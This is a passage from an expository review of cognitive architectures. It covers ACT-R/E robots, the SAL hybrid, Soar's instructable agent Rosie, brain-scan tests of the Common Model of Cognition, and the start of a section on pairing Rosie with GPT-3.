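The group used similar methods for hide-and-seek. Children of three and a half can't fully work out what another person sees, yet they find reasonable hiding places. The model learns from comments on each attempt that some relations, such as being inside or under something, are good for hiding. It reproduced one child's choices over 15 games. A robot running the model learned to hide from laboratory visitors and could then use what it had learned to look for them. About 60 people played or watched, and some offered to take the robot home, but the group did no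 formal evaluation.

### When human limits are useful

Trafton and colleagues accept that human errors don't help a robot navigate, and they say that standard mapping algorithms are more accurate than their spatial modules. They make a better case for using ACT-R/E to help a robot predict what the person beside it will do or forget.

They tested this with storytelling. In ACT-R/E's account, each step of a story leaves a memory that marks the teller's place, and its activation fades during an interruption. If the model can't retrieve any such memory afterwards, it predicts that the teller is lost. The group compared the model with 39 people who had memorised a story and retold it, about half of whom were interrupted. The model came within 3% of the number who needed help.

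A robot then ran the model while listening to 11 new storytellers, and reminded them of their last words when it predicted that they had forgotten. It helped everyone who seemed to need help and gave few unnecessary reminders. Another 11 people told the story to a robot that offered no help. The model, applied to this group afterwards, would have identified over 70% of those who needed it. The groups were small, but the storytellers were about twice as old on average as those in the first experiment, so the model wasn't simply reproducing the behaviour of the people it had been built to fit.

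This job mainly requires a memory that forgets as people do, so ACT-R's psychological constraints are much more useful here than in the drone task, where the agent had to do the work itself.

### SAL: ACT-R with a neural network for vision

ACT-R/E relied on outside software to see, and ACT-R has no theory of how an image becomes a symbol. SAL (Synthesis of ACT-R and Leabra) was an attempt to fill this gap. Leabra, developed by Randall O'Reilly's group at the University of Colorado, models cognition with networks of simulated neurons. In *SAL*, Jilk, Lebiere and colleagues (2008) explain that Leabra could recognise objects in raw images but had not been shown to organise behaviour over several minutes, which ACT-R could do.

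In their demonstration, an agent searched for objects inside the video game Unreal Tournament. The Leabra network replaced the part of ACT-R's visual module that identifies objects. When an operator typed "find armor", ACT-R chose a place to go and an object to look at, and sent the network a picture. If the name the network returned didn't match the request, ACT-R tried another object. Otherwise, it went to the object and picked it up.

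*Developing a Complete and Effective ACT-R Architecture* (Anderson and Lebiere, 2008) describes a search of three rooms with three kinds of object. In a separate test, the image-recognition network recognised 96% of new images. But the agent was given a list of the places it could go and the positions of the objects, so it didn't have to find its way by sight. It also couldn't recognise doorways or recover from a mistaken identification. A search of three rooms is far too little to support Anderson and Lebiere's claim of substantial progress in "understanding the human mind in enough detail to replicate it".

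Another combined model is better evidence about people, because it modelled experimental data on the attentional blink, which LIDA's fourth agent reproduced. Jilk and colleagues report that it also captured finer effects that earlier models missed, such as a smaller blink when people exert less control over their attention. Work on SAL continued until at least 2014, when *Integrating theories of motor sequencing in the SAL hybrid architecture*, by Herd, Szabados and colleagues, extended it to sequences of movements.

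### Four architectures, one task

None of these projects compared ACT-R with another architecture. The Air Force had sponsored such a comparison a few years earlier, called AMBR (Agent-Based Modeling and Behavior Representation). Gluck and Pew explain in *Modeling Human Behavior With Integrated Cognitive Architectures* that the armed services wanted the simulated people in their exercises to be more realistic.

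A team at the company BBN designed a simplified air-traffic control task and collected data from people doing it. Four groups then built models of the task, one each in ACT-R, COGNET/iGEN, D-COG and EPIC-Soar. EPIC-Soar combined Soar with the detailed account of perception and movement in another architecture, EPIC. The first round was about multitasking, since a controller has to deal with several aircraft at once. A later round added learning to classify cases from feedback.

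All four models reproduced the main patterns in the multitasking data, and no architecture was clearly the best. The later round was harder because the modellers saw how people had learned the categories but not how they then classified unfamiliar cases. The models predicted those classifications poorly, and matched them better only after the modellers had seen the data and revised the models.

This is a stricter test than most ACT-R models face. Four different designs matched the same behaviour, which gives some support to Roberts and Pashler's doubts about good fits. Lebiere's *A Theory-Based Model of Cognitive Workload and Its Applications* presents an ACT-R model of a synthetic air-traffic task that also predicts how mental workload varies with the pace of the work and the help the display provides. Such predictions are useful to display designers, even if another architecture could have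 made them.

### What the additions cost

ACT-R's strength as a theory of people comes from its constraints. A buffer holds one chunk, one rule acts at a time, and the timings are supposed to stay the same from task to task. Building practical agents gives programmers reasons to relax these constraints, and Laird observes that they often add buffers for particular tasks. Suppose the drone pilot had separate buffers for the next waypoint, the altitude limit and the photographer's last request. It would never have to retrieve them from memory, so it could never forget them, though a human pilot might. The agent would fly better, but the theory would no longer predict that a pilot might forget.

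Trafton and colleagues argue that nobody can evaluate a cognitive architecture as a whole. They say ACT-R is a general programming language, so someone could use it to simulate any set of data. Instead, they evaluate particular models and combinations of modules. They are right about what can be programmed, but this is a large concession, because Newell wanted the architecture itself to be the theory. In practice, ACT-R constrains models only if modellers leave its structure and constants unchanged, as Anderson's group mostly did with its radar task.

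Some additions do make the theory more testable. ACT-R/E allows the sight of an object to activate the movement for grasping it, which standard ACT-R can't do because it keeps no memory of motor commands. *Cognition for action*, by Harrison and Trafton, uses this addition to reproduce a small but reliable effect of that kind from psychology experiments, in simulation and on a humanoid robot. The change applies to every object and every movement, so other experiments could prove it wrong, which isn't true of a buffer that exists only to hold altitude limits.

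SAL also challenged a core assumption of ACT-R, that a rule acts only when its conditions match exactly. Anderson and Lebiere concluded from the work on Leabra that this was untenable on both biological and practical grounds, and they proposed letting the best partial match act when nothing better was available. That would make an agent more robust to the unexpected, but it is also harder to get a definite prediction from a rule that can act on a partial match.

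The synthetic teammate came closest to being a complete agent, but its psychological constraints were tested the least. Cooke and colleagues compared its scores with those of human pilots, but not the time it took over each step or the kinds of mistakes it made. They also had no conventionally programmed pilot to compare it with. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether building the pilot in ACT-R made it a better teammate, or whether it still worked enough like a human mind to count as a model of one.

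## Rosie: a Soar robot that learns tasks from instruction

Rosie, a Soar agent that Laird's group at Michigan began in 2011, gets part of its knowledge from a teacher, whereas TacAir-Soar's developers had to write its expert knowledge by hand. The teacher types a command that is new to Rosie, such as "Discard the soda", answers its questions and tells it what to do when it gets stuck. Rosie converts the conversation into rules and can then do the task without help.

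Rosie's forerunner was Instructo-Soar, which Scott Huffman built in 1993. *Flexibly Instructable Agents* (Huffman and Laird, 1995) explains that it started with a set of simple actions and learned to combine them into procedures through a dialogue in English. *Learning Goal-Oriented Hierarchical Tasks from Situated Interactive Instruction* (Mohan and Laird, 2014) reports that Instructo-Soar needed *n* guided run-throughs to learn a task with *n* actions, so the teacher had to lead it through a five-step task five times. Rosie can learn such a task from one run-through, partly because Soar now has a memory for events, which lets Rosie go back over the whole lesson.

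### What Soar gained after 2000

Early versions of Soar kept all long-term knowledge in rules. Rules suit skills but are awkward for facts, because an agent may need the same fact in situations that match no rule's conditions.

Soar now stores facts in a separate semantic memory, as networks of linked symbols. To retrieve one, the agent puts a partial description, such as "a room with a trash can", in a buffer, and the memory returns the best match in full. Laird points out that the agent could find the same trash can by its colour or its size. When several facts fit, Soar chooses between them by activation, an idea its designers took from ACT-R. If an agent is canoeing down a river, for example, the concept of a river passes activation to the riverside meaning of "bank". The agent has to store facts deliberately, or a programmer can load them from an existing database.

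Soar, by contrast, fills episodic memory automatically, saving a snapshot of the agent's situation at the end of every decision. The agent can later describe part of a situation, retrieve the closest match, and step forwards or backwards from there. TacAir-Soar's developers had to build such a record themselves. To save space, Soar stores only what changed between snapshots, but retrieval still slows as episodes accumulate.

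The spatial-visual system handles information that symbols lose. The symbol "left of", for example, doesn't specify whether a robot's arm will hit the box as it passes. The system keeps a three-dimensional model of the scene, which the agent can query for particular properties and relations. The agent can also add imaginary objects or movements to the model and check for collisions. When a robot arm hides a block from the camera, the agent can use the model to work out that the block is still there.

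The fourth addition, reinforcement learning, adjusts the agent's choice between operators. Some rules now create numeric preferences, which estimate the future reward from choosing an operator in a given situation. In one standard method that Soar supports, the estimate changes after each step as follows:

Q_new = Q + α(r + γQ′ − Q)

Q is the estimate for the operator just used, r is the reward that followed, and Q′ is the estimate for the next operator selected. The learning rate is α, and γ reduces the weight of future rewards. Suppose a robot's estimate for moving forward is 2, the move brings no reward, and the estimate for its next move is 5. If α is 0.2 and γ is 0.9, the estimate for moving forward rises to 2.5. A reward at the end of a task therefore gradually raises the estimates for the steps that led to it.

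Soar uses these numbers only if its other preferences leave the choice open. A programmer can therefore forbid collisions from the start and let the robot learn by trial and error whether to approach an object quickly or slowly. Rosie's lessons depend much more on the two new memories than on reinforcement learning, because a teacher who states the goal and suggests a step removes much of the need for trial and error.

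### Learning to discard a soda can

Rosie has controlled a table-top arm, a four-wheeled robot and a Fetch, which is a mobile robot with an arm. *Interactively Learning a Blend of Goal-Based and Procedural Tasks* (Mininger and Laird, 2018) describes how Rosie learns to discard a can of soda.

Rosie represents its surroundings in working memory as objects, people and places, with simple statements about them, such as "this object is red" or "this object is in a certain room". When told "Discard the soda", Rosie parses the sentence and matches "the soda" to one of these objects. "Discard" is new to Rosie, so it creates an entry for the verb in semantic memory, with a slot for the thing to discard.

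It then tries to do the task and reaches an impasse, because it has no goal. Rosie asks, "What is the goal?", and the teacher replies that the goal is for the soda to be in the garbage. Rosie now has to generalise from a single example, and it does so by comparing the two sentences. The soda appeared in the command, so Rosie assumes that other objects could take its place. The garbage appeared only in the goal, so Rosie treats it as part of what "discard" means. It stores the goal in semantic memory, and chunking produces a rule that amounts to this:

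> If the task is to discard an object, the goal is for that object to be in the garbage.

Next, Rosie searches for a way to reach the goal by simulating the actions it already has. The search finds no first step, so Rosie asks what to do next, and the teacher tells it to pick up the soda. Once Rosie is holding the soda, the search finds the two remaining steps, approaching the garbage and putting the soda in it, and Rosie carries them out.

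At this point Rosie has completed the task but has no rules for when to take each step. It picked up the can only because the teacher told it to. It therefore retrieves the starting situation from episodic memory and simulates the whole task again, working out why each step helped. Chunking turns this reasoning into rules, one of which is roughly:

> If the task is to discard an object, and the robot is holding it and is near the garbage, put it in the garbage.

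This rule would apply just as well to an apple core in another room, so Rosie can carry out the next "discard" command without instruction. Rosie also learns when discarding is possible and what it achieves, and can then use discarding as a step in a larger task.

Rosie keeps the goal of a task as well as the steps, so it can adapt when a learned step fails, which it could not do from the steps alone. If the garbage is out of sight next time, for example, the step of approaching it will fail. Rosie can then search again for steps that reach the goal and add one to find the garbage.

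This method is called explanation-based learning, and it can generalise from one example because the agent already has much relevant knowledge. Programmers gave Rosie its basic actions and models of what those actions do. Without such a model, Rosie can't explain why a step worked. Some tasks also don't aim at a final state. For example, a robot on patrol just has to visit certain rooms. Mininger and Laird therefore extended Rosie to store a sequence of steps when it has no such goal or can't explain how the steps achieve it.

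The teacher can also tell Rosie when to consult its memory. *Grounding Language for Interactive Task Learning* (Lindes, Mininger and colleagues, 2017) describes a lesson in which Rosie has to deliver a package to Alice. Rosie picks up the package but can't find her, so it asks for help. The teacher replies, "Think of an office for Alice", and Rosie goes to her office and gives her the package.

Earlier ACT-R models, including the radar model that turned written directions into rules, had also learned from instructions. In *A Computational Model for Situated Task Learning with Interactive Instruction*, Mohan, Kirk and Laird (2013) contrast such models, whose instructions were already in declarative memory, with a learner that shares a setting with its teacher. Rosie can ask for an instruction when it needs one. ACT-R researchers compared their model's learning with people's in detail, whereas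 the main tests of Rosie measured how efficiently it learned.

### How much teaching it takes

Mohan and Laird tested Rosie in a table-top kitchen, where a robot arm moved foam blocks between a table, a pantry, a stove and a garbage area. A Kinect camera supplied the colour, shape, size and position of each block, and the teacher could point to a block by clicking on it in the video (Mohan, Mininger and Laird, 2016, *Towards an Indexical Model of Situated Language Comprehension for Cognitive Agents*). The cooking was simulated. If a block was on the stove when Rosie turned the stove on, the program marked the block as cooked.

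Rosie could learn some of the vocabulary too. *Acquiring Grounded Representations of Words with Situated Interactive Instruction*, first published in 2012, describes how it learned adjectives, nouns, prepositions and verbs. If Rosie didn't know the word "red", for instance, it could ask the teacher to show it some red things.

To teach Rosie to store a red cylinder, the teacher gave the command and described the goal of having the cylinder in the pantry and the pantry closed. The teacher then needed only four more replies, telling Rosie to open the pantry, move the cylinder there and close the pantry, and finally saying "You are done."

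Mohan and Laird then tested how quickly Rosie stopped needing help when the objects and starting conditions varied. They worked mostly in simulation, and ran a sample of the scenarios successfully on the real arm. The task "place" had 128 possible versions, because the teacher could name different objects, locations and spatial relations. After six attempts, Rosie had learned to handle all 128 and needed only one interaction per attempt, presumably the command itself.

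Rosie could also replace some of the teaching with its own search. With search turned off, it had to ask about every step of storing an object. When it could look four steps ahead, it found the whole solution from the goal without asking about any step, but it spent longer searching. The researchers set the search depth in advance, and hoped that a later version would decide for itself whether searching or asking was likely to take more effort.

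They measured transfer by teaching seven tasks in sequence and counting interactions. In one condition, Rosie couldn't learn subtasks and lost what it had learned when each task ended. In another, it could learn a subtask and reuse it within the same task. In a third, it also kept its knowledge from one task to the next. Stacking three blocks means placing a block twice, so learning "place" as a subtask saved some teaching even within that task, and having learned it in an earlier task saved more. Storing an object involves placing something only once, so learning "place" helped only if it had happened in an earlier task.

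These savings are an advantage over R1-Soar, which learned little from one computer order that it could use on the next. But they depended on the teacher, who broke each task into parts that other tasks could share. The method can also overgeneralise. If eggs belong in the fridge and rice in the cupboard, Rosie can't represent "store" properly, because the method treats the destination as independent of the object. Mohan and Laird also assumed that the teacher never made mistakes.

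### Sixty games

Games are a harder test of Rosie's range because each has its own legal moves, goals and vocabulary. *Learning Hierarchical Symbolic Representations to Support Interactive Task Learning and Knowledge Transfer* (Kirk and Laird, 2019) includes part of a lesson in tic-tac-toe, played with red and blue blocks on a grid. The teacher sets up a winning position and explains that the goal is to have three captured locations in a line.

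Rosie asks what "captured" means, and learns that a location is captured if it is below a red block. In the example, four locations qualify. Rosie forms every group of three from them, but it has no definition of "in a line", so it asks about that too. The teacher replies, "If the locations are linear then they are in a line." Rosie can now pick out the one winning group. The second definition works only because Rosie can already test whether locations are linear, so Rosie learns just a new name for a concept it already had. "Captured" is a better example of learning, because it combines a colour and a spatial relation into a new concept.

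Kirk and Laird taught Rosie 40 games and puzzles, one after another, in 1,000 random orders, and counted the words each game needed. Rosie learned every game correctly in every order. A game took far fewer words to teach when Rosie had already learned similar ones. Killer Sudoku, a version of Sudoku with extra rules about sums, needed less than a third as many words when it came last as when it came first. By the end, some sliding-tile puzzles took only 31 words. Learning unrelated games reduced the number of words very little.

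The researchers set up the experiment to favour transfer. The teacher was a script that never explained a concept Rosie had already learned. They also described the games as similarly as possible and gave each word only one meaning, which isn't how people normally explain games.

They therefore looked separately at words with several meanings. In one case, Rosie had learned that a "clear" location could be one with nothing on it or one with no mark on it. In a new puzzle about frogs and toads, the first meaning allowed one move and the second allowed two. Rosie asked the teacher how many moves were possible and used the answer to choose the right meaning. If both meanings had given the same numbers throughout, Rosie would have asked for a different example. This method resolves a misunderstanding efficiently, but Kirk and Laird demonstrated it on selected cases and did not measure how often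 it works.

Kirk's (2019) dissertation on the same research, *Learning Hierarchical Compositional Task Definitions through Online Situated Interactive Language Instruction*, raised the total to 60 games and puzzles. Kirk also found that in one group of tasks, some teaching orders made a later task harder to teach or led Rosie to transfer the wrong knowledge from earlier tasks.

For Rosie, learning a game means learning its rules. It then searches for good moves, but these experiments do not show that it plays well. Chess was difficult because Rosie cannot focus on part of a scene, so checking the relations between many pieces takes a lot of computation.

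### Guarding a barracks

*Expanding Task Diversity in Explanation-Based Interactive Task Learning* (Mininger, 2021) extended Rosie from moving objects to tasks that also involve communication and memory, and added conditions and repetition. For example, a teacher could tell Rosie to do something only if a light was off, or to keep going until someone arrived. Once Rosie had learned a task, it could combine the task with such conditions without further instruction.

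*A Demonstration of Compositional, Hierarchical Interactive Task Learning* (Mininger and Laird, 2022) describes the longest demonstration, in which Rosie learned a guard's job in a simulated barracks. Rosie learned to inspect different kinds of room. At a sentry post, for instance, it had to check for a sentry and a fire extinguisher, and fetch an extinguisher if there wasn't one. It also learned to raise a fire alarm and report the location to the commanding officer. Finally, it learned to ask who would relieve it, remember the answer, and repeat its patrol until that person appeared.

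The teaching took 17 minutes, during which Rosie carried out 224 tasks. Rosie then did the job, with some variations, for 28 minutes, carrying out 389 tasks without asking any questions. The job was much longer and more varied than storing a cylinder, and a person taught it without writing any rules. But the simulation identified every object correctly, and each action on an object was a single command. A real robot would sometimes mistake a fire extinguisher for something else, or drop it. The demonstration is good evidence that Rosie can learn the structure of a job, but it provides little evidence about whether a robot could do that job in a real building.

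### What Rosie can't learn

In 1987, the designers of Soar listed learning from instruction among the things it couldn't do. Rosie can do this, and Laird counts it as a success, but he acknowledges its limits. Rosie understands only a restricted form of English. The ability also belongs to Rosie rather than to Soar itself, so another Soar agent would need the same knowledge of language before anyone could teach it this way. Before any instruction begins, Rosie already has basic actions, spatial relations, ways of asking questions and procedures for interpreting the answers.

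The larger problem is that Rosie is "unable to get very far on its own" without close human guidance. It can't independently learn new abstract concepts, such as "captured", or new abstract operators, such as "discard". A teacher has to notice that the concept would be useful, name it and define it. Rosie learns so quickly mostly because the teacher has already decided what matters.

Laird mentions one project that might reduce this dependence. Steven Jones's IBMEA, begun in 2020, uses episodic memories to learn what actions do, and then plans with that knowledge. The Soar group has also tried using a language model in place of the human instructor. Neither approach would remove the need for Rosie's built-in knowledge, and Laird writes that Soar agents still can't "bootstrap" themselves from the architecture and innate knowledge to perform a broad range of tasks.

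## The Common Model of Cognition: what the architectures share

Soar and ACT-R started from different designs, but by the 2010s they had many parts in common, including the idea of activation, which Soar's designers had borrowed from ACT-R. In 2017 Laird, Christian Lebiere of the ACT-R group, and Rosenbloom proposed that this overlap amounted to a first consensus about the structure of human-like minds. Rosenbloom had gone on from Soar to build a third architecture, Sigma. The three called their proposal a "standard model of the mind", after the standard model of particle physics. Researchers now usually call it the Common Model of Cognition.

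The Common Model is a description of features that several architectures share, not a program that anyone can run. It leaves out whatever the architectures' designers disagree about. USC ICT's *2017 Symposium* explains that an omission often means researchers still need to reach a consensus, not that the missing part is unimportant.

### The model's commitments

In the 2022 comparison of ACT-R and Soar, Laird sets out the model's main commitments:

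- A mind has five fixed parts: perception, motor control, working memory, procedural memory and declarative memory. Learning changes what the memories contain, but not the parts or the links between them.
- The parts run at the same time and exchange information through buffers in working memory. Perception also has a direct link to motor control.
- Procedural memory holds rule-like knowledge and selects one action per cycle. The action might change working memory, request a fact or send a motor command. In people, a cycle takes about 50 milliseconds.
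- Complex thought consists of many such cycles. It needs no separate module for planning, language or metacognition.
- Long-term memories hold symbols, along with numbers such as activation and utility that influence which items the architecture selects.
- An agent learns new rules by combining steps it has already carried out. It also learns from reward which actions to prefer, and adds facts to declarative memory.

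The model doesn't specify whether procedural memory selects a single rule or a larger unit. Laird also lists human abilities that neither ACT-R nor Soar explains well, such as the feeling that a forgotten name is on the tip of one's tongue, or a sense of how long ago something happened. AAAI's *A Standard Model of the Mind* lists more than thirty papers from the symposium, including proposals to add emotion, motivation, mental imagery and a body.

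### One puzzle in two architectures

ACT-R and Soar both fit this description, but Laird identifies several differences in how they work:

| | ACT-R | Soar |
|---|---|---|
| Working memory | A fixed set of buffers, each holding one ACT-R chunk | A network of any size |
| What a cycle selects | One rule | One operator, which many rules propose, evaluate and apply |
| Basis for choosing | Utility | Utility, and preferences such as "better than" or "reject" |
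| When knowledge runs out | Nothing reports the failure | An impasse, followed by a substate |
| Declarative memory | One store | Separate semantic and episodic stores |

A small puzzle illustrates these differences. An agent has an empty 3-litre jug and an empty 5-litre jug, and has to measure out 2 litres. The quickest solution is to fill the large jug and pour from it until the small one is full. *Enabling Formal Verification in a Common Model of Cognition* (Ganeriwala, Matsumuro and colleagues, 2026) describes versions of this puzzle for both architectures.

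At the start, Soar's rules propose two operators, filling the small jug and filling the large one. If no rule prefers either, Soar reaches an impasse and can look ahead in a substate. There it simulates filling the large jug and pouring, finds that 2 litres remain, and creates a preference for filling the large jug. This takes several cycles before Soar acts, but chunking then produces a rule that makes the same choice immediately next time. In the version by Ganeriwala and colleagues, Soar also uses episodic memory to avoid returning to earlier positions.

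An ACT-R model keeps the water levels in its imaginal buffer. Two rules match the starting position, and the model picks the one with the higher utility after adding noise. If the utilities are equal, it chooses at random. A model that fills the small jug first needs at least four moves to reach 2 litres. When new levels replace the old ones, the old ones go into declarative memory, and the model may later fail to retrieve them. Ganeriwala and colleagues gave their model rules to reject any move that returns to an earlier position or leaves both jugs full or both empty. They warn that the model could still loop without an added way to plan.

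A programmer could make either architecture behave more like the other. ACT-R rules can store imagined positions in declarative memory and retrieve them, which allows some planning, and a Soar rule can mark the two operators as indifferent so that Soar picks one at random. The architectures differ in what they make easy. Soar automatically creates an occasion to plan, while ACT-R more naturally explains how a person loses track halfway through.

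ACT-R's activation equations produce the fan effect, a delay that occurs when a person or place has many facts linked to it. Ganeriwala and colleagues imitated this delay in the Soar version by requiring extra decision cycles when several memories matched.

Laird considers the organisation of working memory perhaps the most fundamental difference, and the split in declarative memory the least fundamental. He suggests a hybrid with Soar's operators, a limited working memory and perhaps one extra buffer for impasses. This would allow at least one level of reasoning about the agent's own thinking, but nobody knows whether it would be enough for the complex behaviour of Soar agents.

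### A test with brain scans

In 2021 Andrea Stocco and colleagues, including the three researchers who proposed the Common Model, tested whether the brain's large-scale connections follow it. They used fMRI scans of 200 people from the Human Connectome Project, a large collection of data from healthy young adults. The scans were taken during six tasks covering working memory, emotion recognition, decision-making, analogical reasoning, language, arithmetic and social inference.

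Sibert, Hake and Stocco (2022), in *The Structured Mind at Rest*, describe the method, dynamic causal modelling. The researchers first matched each part of the model with a region: sensory areas for perception, motor cortex for action, prefrontal cortex for working memory, the basal ganglia for procedural memory, and the medial temporal lobe for long-term declarative memory. They then described how activity changes over time with the equation

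dy/dt = Ay + Cx

Here *y* is the activity of the five regions and *x* is the timing of events in the task. The matrix C sets how strongly those events drive each region, and A holds the strengths of the connections between regions. If a proposed layout has no connection from long-term memory to the motor region, that entry in A is zero, and long-term memory can affect movement only through other regions. The researchers estimate the remaining values, predict the fMRI signal and compare the prediction with the scans. The comparison penalises layouts for complexity, since extra connections make any layout easier to fit.

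Stocco and colleagues compared the Common Model with six rival models. In three of them, all information passed through a single hub, which was the prefrontal cortex, the basal ganglia or the temporal lobe. In the other three, information moved up a hierarchy from perception to action, with the basal ganglia at different points in it. The Common Model fitted the data far better than all six, both within each domain and overall.

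One of the layouts that did worse than the Common Model had the basal ganglia as its hub and came from Anderson's work on ACT-R. Its worse performance is further evidence against the idea that everything passes through production rules. But all seven layouts contained the same five regions, so the result supports a pattern of connections and provides little evidence about whether the mind has those five parts. The Common Model is nearly identical to the layout with a prefrontal hub, but adds a direct link from perception to action.

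Sibert and colleagues then tested the same layouts on 168 people who were resting in the scanner. Because there were no task events to use as inputs, they modeled the input to each region as slow waves of four frequencies. The Common Model again outperformed the other layouts, and its connection strengths correlated at 0.83 with those from the tasks, about as closely as the tasks correlated with one another.

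The odds in favour of the Common Model exceeded 10^250 to 1 against every rival. This figure assumes that everyone has the same layout, so the odds multiply across people, and only about 31 to 1 per person would produce the same total. Allowing layouts to differ between people gave an estimated 96.4% probability that the Common Model was the most common one. That is still strong evidence, but only relative to the six alternatives chosen for comparison.

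Steffen and Sibert (2025), in *Less Than the Sum of its Parts*, raised a more serious problem. They repeated the comparison on 100 people doing the social task, and the Common Model again came first. They then checked each region separately, asking whether the model predicted its signal better than a flat line at the average:

| Region | People for whom the model beat the flat line |
|---|---|
| Perception | 94 |
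| Working memory | 54 |
| Motor control | 45 |
| Procedural memory | 9 |
| Long-term memory | 5 |

The model passed this test in all five regions for only two people. The rival layouts did no better, so this doesn't explain why the Common Model won. But the division between the two long-term memories is central to the Common Model, and if a layout captures almost nothing about those memories, the overall result can't be good evidence about how they connect to the rest.

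Steffen and Sibert don't think their findings invalidate the earlier results. The basal ganglia are small, deep in the brain and hard to scan, and a region can be essential to a task without its activity differing between conditions. They also suggest that the Common Model may have outperformed the alternatives partly because it has slightly more connections. The comparison penalizes complexity, but nobody has checked how well that penalty works when some regions fit badly. They propose comparing the Common Model with random layouts that have the same number of connections. If those did equally well, the earlier results would be very weak evidence for the Common Model.

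Hake, Sibert and Stocco (2021), in *Inferring a cognitive architecture from multi-task neuroimaging data*, derived a network from the task scans instead of comparing rivals chosen in advance. They tested whether activity in one region helped to predict later activity in another. The resulting network shared many connections with the Common Model. This helps to answer the worry about badly chosen rivals, but the study used the same scans, so it isn't an independent replication.

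### Convergence or common descent

The 2017 argument is that agreement between architectures suggests their designers are finding the truth. Agreement is much better evidence when the groups could easily have reached different answers, but these groups share people as well as ideas. Rosenbloom worked on both Soar and Sigma, and Newell and Anderson were colleagues at Carnegie Mellon. Lebiere has worked on ACT-R since 1991 and wrote a book with Anderson, according to the biographies in Interalia Magazine's *Cross-pollination among neuroscience, psychology and AI research yields a foundational understanding*. ACT-R and Soar both inherited production rules from Newell and Simon, so their agreement on rule-like knowledge counts roughly as a single piece of evidence. Soar also borrowed its use of activation from ACT-R.

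Some of the convergence is more informative because practical problems, rather than a wish to agree, seem to have forced it. In two cases, Soar's designers replaced a simpler design with one that ACT-R already used. They eventually separated facts from skills. Laird also reports that when the Soar group tried to model human skill learning closely, they had to change the architecture so that an agent learned a rule several times before using it.

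Researchers from a different tradition would provide a better test of the consensus. Stewart and Eliasmith, who model cognition with simulated neurons, wanted a standard model to include continuous states, timing, actions and learning, as well as several parallel control loops, which conflict with selecting one action at a time. In *Continuous and Parallel* (2017), they conceded that it was still unclear how to combine these features or what the benefits would be, but their objections suggest that the consensus is narrower than the word "standard" implied.

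Others disputed the comparison with physics. *Towards a Comprehensive Standard Model of Human-like Minds* (2017) points out that the proposal has no equivalent of the symmetry laws that let physicists make predictions, and that researchers have no agreed level of detail at which to list the parts of a mind. It also warns that settling on a model too early could push promising alternatives aside.

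Bello and Bringsjord (2017), in *Two Problems Afflicting the Search for a Standard Model of the Mind*, argued that lining up boxes and arrows doesn't prove convergence. They asked for theorems instead. For example, the designers could write the fact that any number multiplied by 1 equals itself in the notations of ACT-R, Soar and Sigma, then prove that the three versions are logically equivalent. They are right that a shared diagram can hide large differences, as the jug puzzle shows, but these proofs would test only the notations. Two architectures could express the same arithmetic and still differ in what they remember, how long they take and what they do next, and those differences matter more for a theory of mind.

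### Where LIDA fits

LIDA is a useful comparison because Franklin's group started from Baars's theory of consciousness rather than from production systems. Like the Common Model, it has a repeated cycle, separate memories for different kinds of knowledge, and action selection that picks from candidate schemes, which resemble rules. It also builds planning out of many cycles, without a planning module. The agreement isn't fully independent, since Franklin's group knew the work on Soar and ACT-R, but it is harder to explain by shared ancestry than the agreement between those two.

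LIDA's broadcast does not fit the Common Model. In the Common Model, procedural memory can respond to anything in working memory, but in LIDA the contents of the workspace first compete, and the broadcast sends only the winning coalition to procedural memory. LIDA also learns only from the broadcast, whereas ACT-R and Soar can learn a rule without this competition. Franklin notes in *LIDA* (2014) that other architectures rarely include a general mechanism for attention.

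The Common Model shares some of LIDA's asynchronous processing, because its modules also run independently, but the two models impose order differently. The Common Model selects one action at a time, and an action normally has to request a memory before the agent can use it. In LIDA, items in the workspace can trigger the retrieval of memories without a request, and codelets work on the results whenever they find something relevant. Franklin describes LIDA's broadcast as the only process that is almost global, and says it keeps the overlapping cycles in sequence.

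Working memory in the Common Model arguably already amounts to a broadcast, because the other modules can access its contents. Bello and Bringsjord considered this view and found that it made ACT-R and Soar look less alike. If being conscious of something means having it in working memory, ACT-R is conscious of very little at a time and Soar of a potentially unlimited amount. Laird had suggested to Bello that conscious deliberation might instead correspond to Soar's substates, but ACT-R has no substates.

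The Common Model's defenders can reply that the model omits consciousness because there is no consensus about it. Bello and Bringsjord answer that there is no consensus about working memory either, yet the model includes it. Their point is fair, though researchers can agree more easily on the need for a short-term store than on what consciousness does. LIDA's designers, by contrast, put a contested theory of consciousness at the centre of their architecture. No title in the LIDA group's list of *Papers* mentions the Common Model, although in 2020 Kugele and Franklin did propose a shared vocabulary for activation across architectures.

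### Extending the model

Researchers have continued to propose additions to the Common Model, including emotion, metacognition and language, and some have used it as a plan for agents built around language models. In *Leveraging large-scale brain connectivity data to explore and expand the common model*, Steffen and Sibert (2023) planned to add components to the model and check each expanded version against brain scans. Their 2025 results suggest that this would be harder, because the method would detect a new component only if its signal were strong enough.

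Ganeriwala and colleagues want programmers to describe an agent once in the terms of the Common Model, then have the description translated automatically into ACT-R, Soar and a form that a model checker can analyse. A model checker is a program that examines the states a system can reach. It could show, for instance, whether an agent solving the jug puzzle is certain to stop. In 2025 the group described such a system for Soar agents only.

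The 2026 paper reports a first step towards this. The researchers translated three small tasks by hand, including the jug puzzle, but did not run the automated checks. They also left out ACT-R's random variation in memory and Soar's chunking, because both are hard to express in a simple list of states and transitions. Much of the two architectures' account of human memory and learning depends on those features, so a tool that checks only the shared parts could miss errors that come from the rest.

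## The architectures and large language models

Soar and ACT-R agents have always got most of their knowledge from people, either programmers (as with TacAir-Soar) or a teacher (as with Rosie). A large language model is a neural network trained on vast amounts of text to predict the next word or part of a word. This training also gives it much everyday knowledge that nobody has to write down as rules, so researchers have tried to combine such models with the older architectures. The models are also rivals to the architectures, both as a basis for general agents and as predictors of human behaviour.

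### A language model as Rosie's teacher

*Integrating Diverse Knowledge Sources for Online One-shot Learning of Novel Tasks* (Kirk, Wray and colleagues, 2022) describes a Soar agent for a simulated office robot that drew on a language model as well as human instruction and its own search. *Improving Knowledge Extraction from LLMs for Task Learning through Agent Analysis* (Kirk, Wray and colleagues, 2024) describes using GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, in place of the person who tells Rosie the goal.

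GPT-3 knew where people keep things but not what this robot could see, lift or understand. It might suggest putting the dish rack in a cabinet when the robot couldn't move the rack and there was no cabinet in view. When the robot had to tidy a kitchen, over 70% of GPT-3's answers would have failed if it had acted on them. The researchers' method, STARS, therefore makes the agent check each answer first:

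1. The agent asks GPT-3 for the goal for an object, such as a mug in the dish rack, and collects several likely answers.
2. It simulates using each answer. It tests whether it can parse the sentence, find every object mentioned and move the ones that have to move.
3. If an answer fails, the agent returns it to GPT-3 with the specific objection, such as "Rack is not grabbable", and gets new answers.
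4. GPT-4, a later OpenAI model, picks the most reasonable of the remaining goals. The agent can also ask the user to confirm it with a yes or no.

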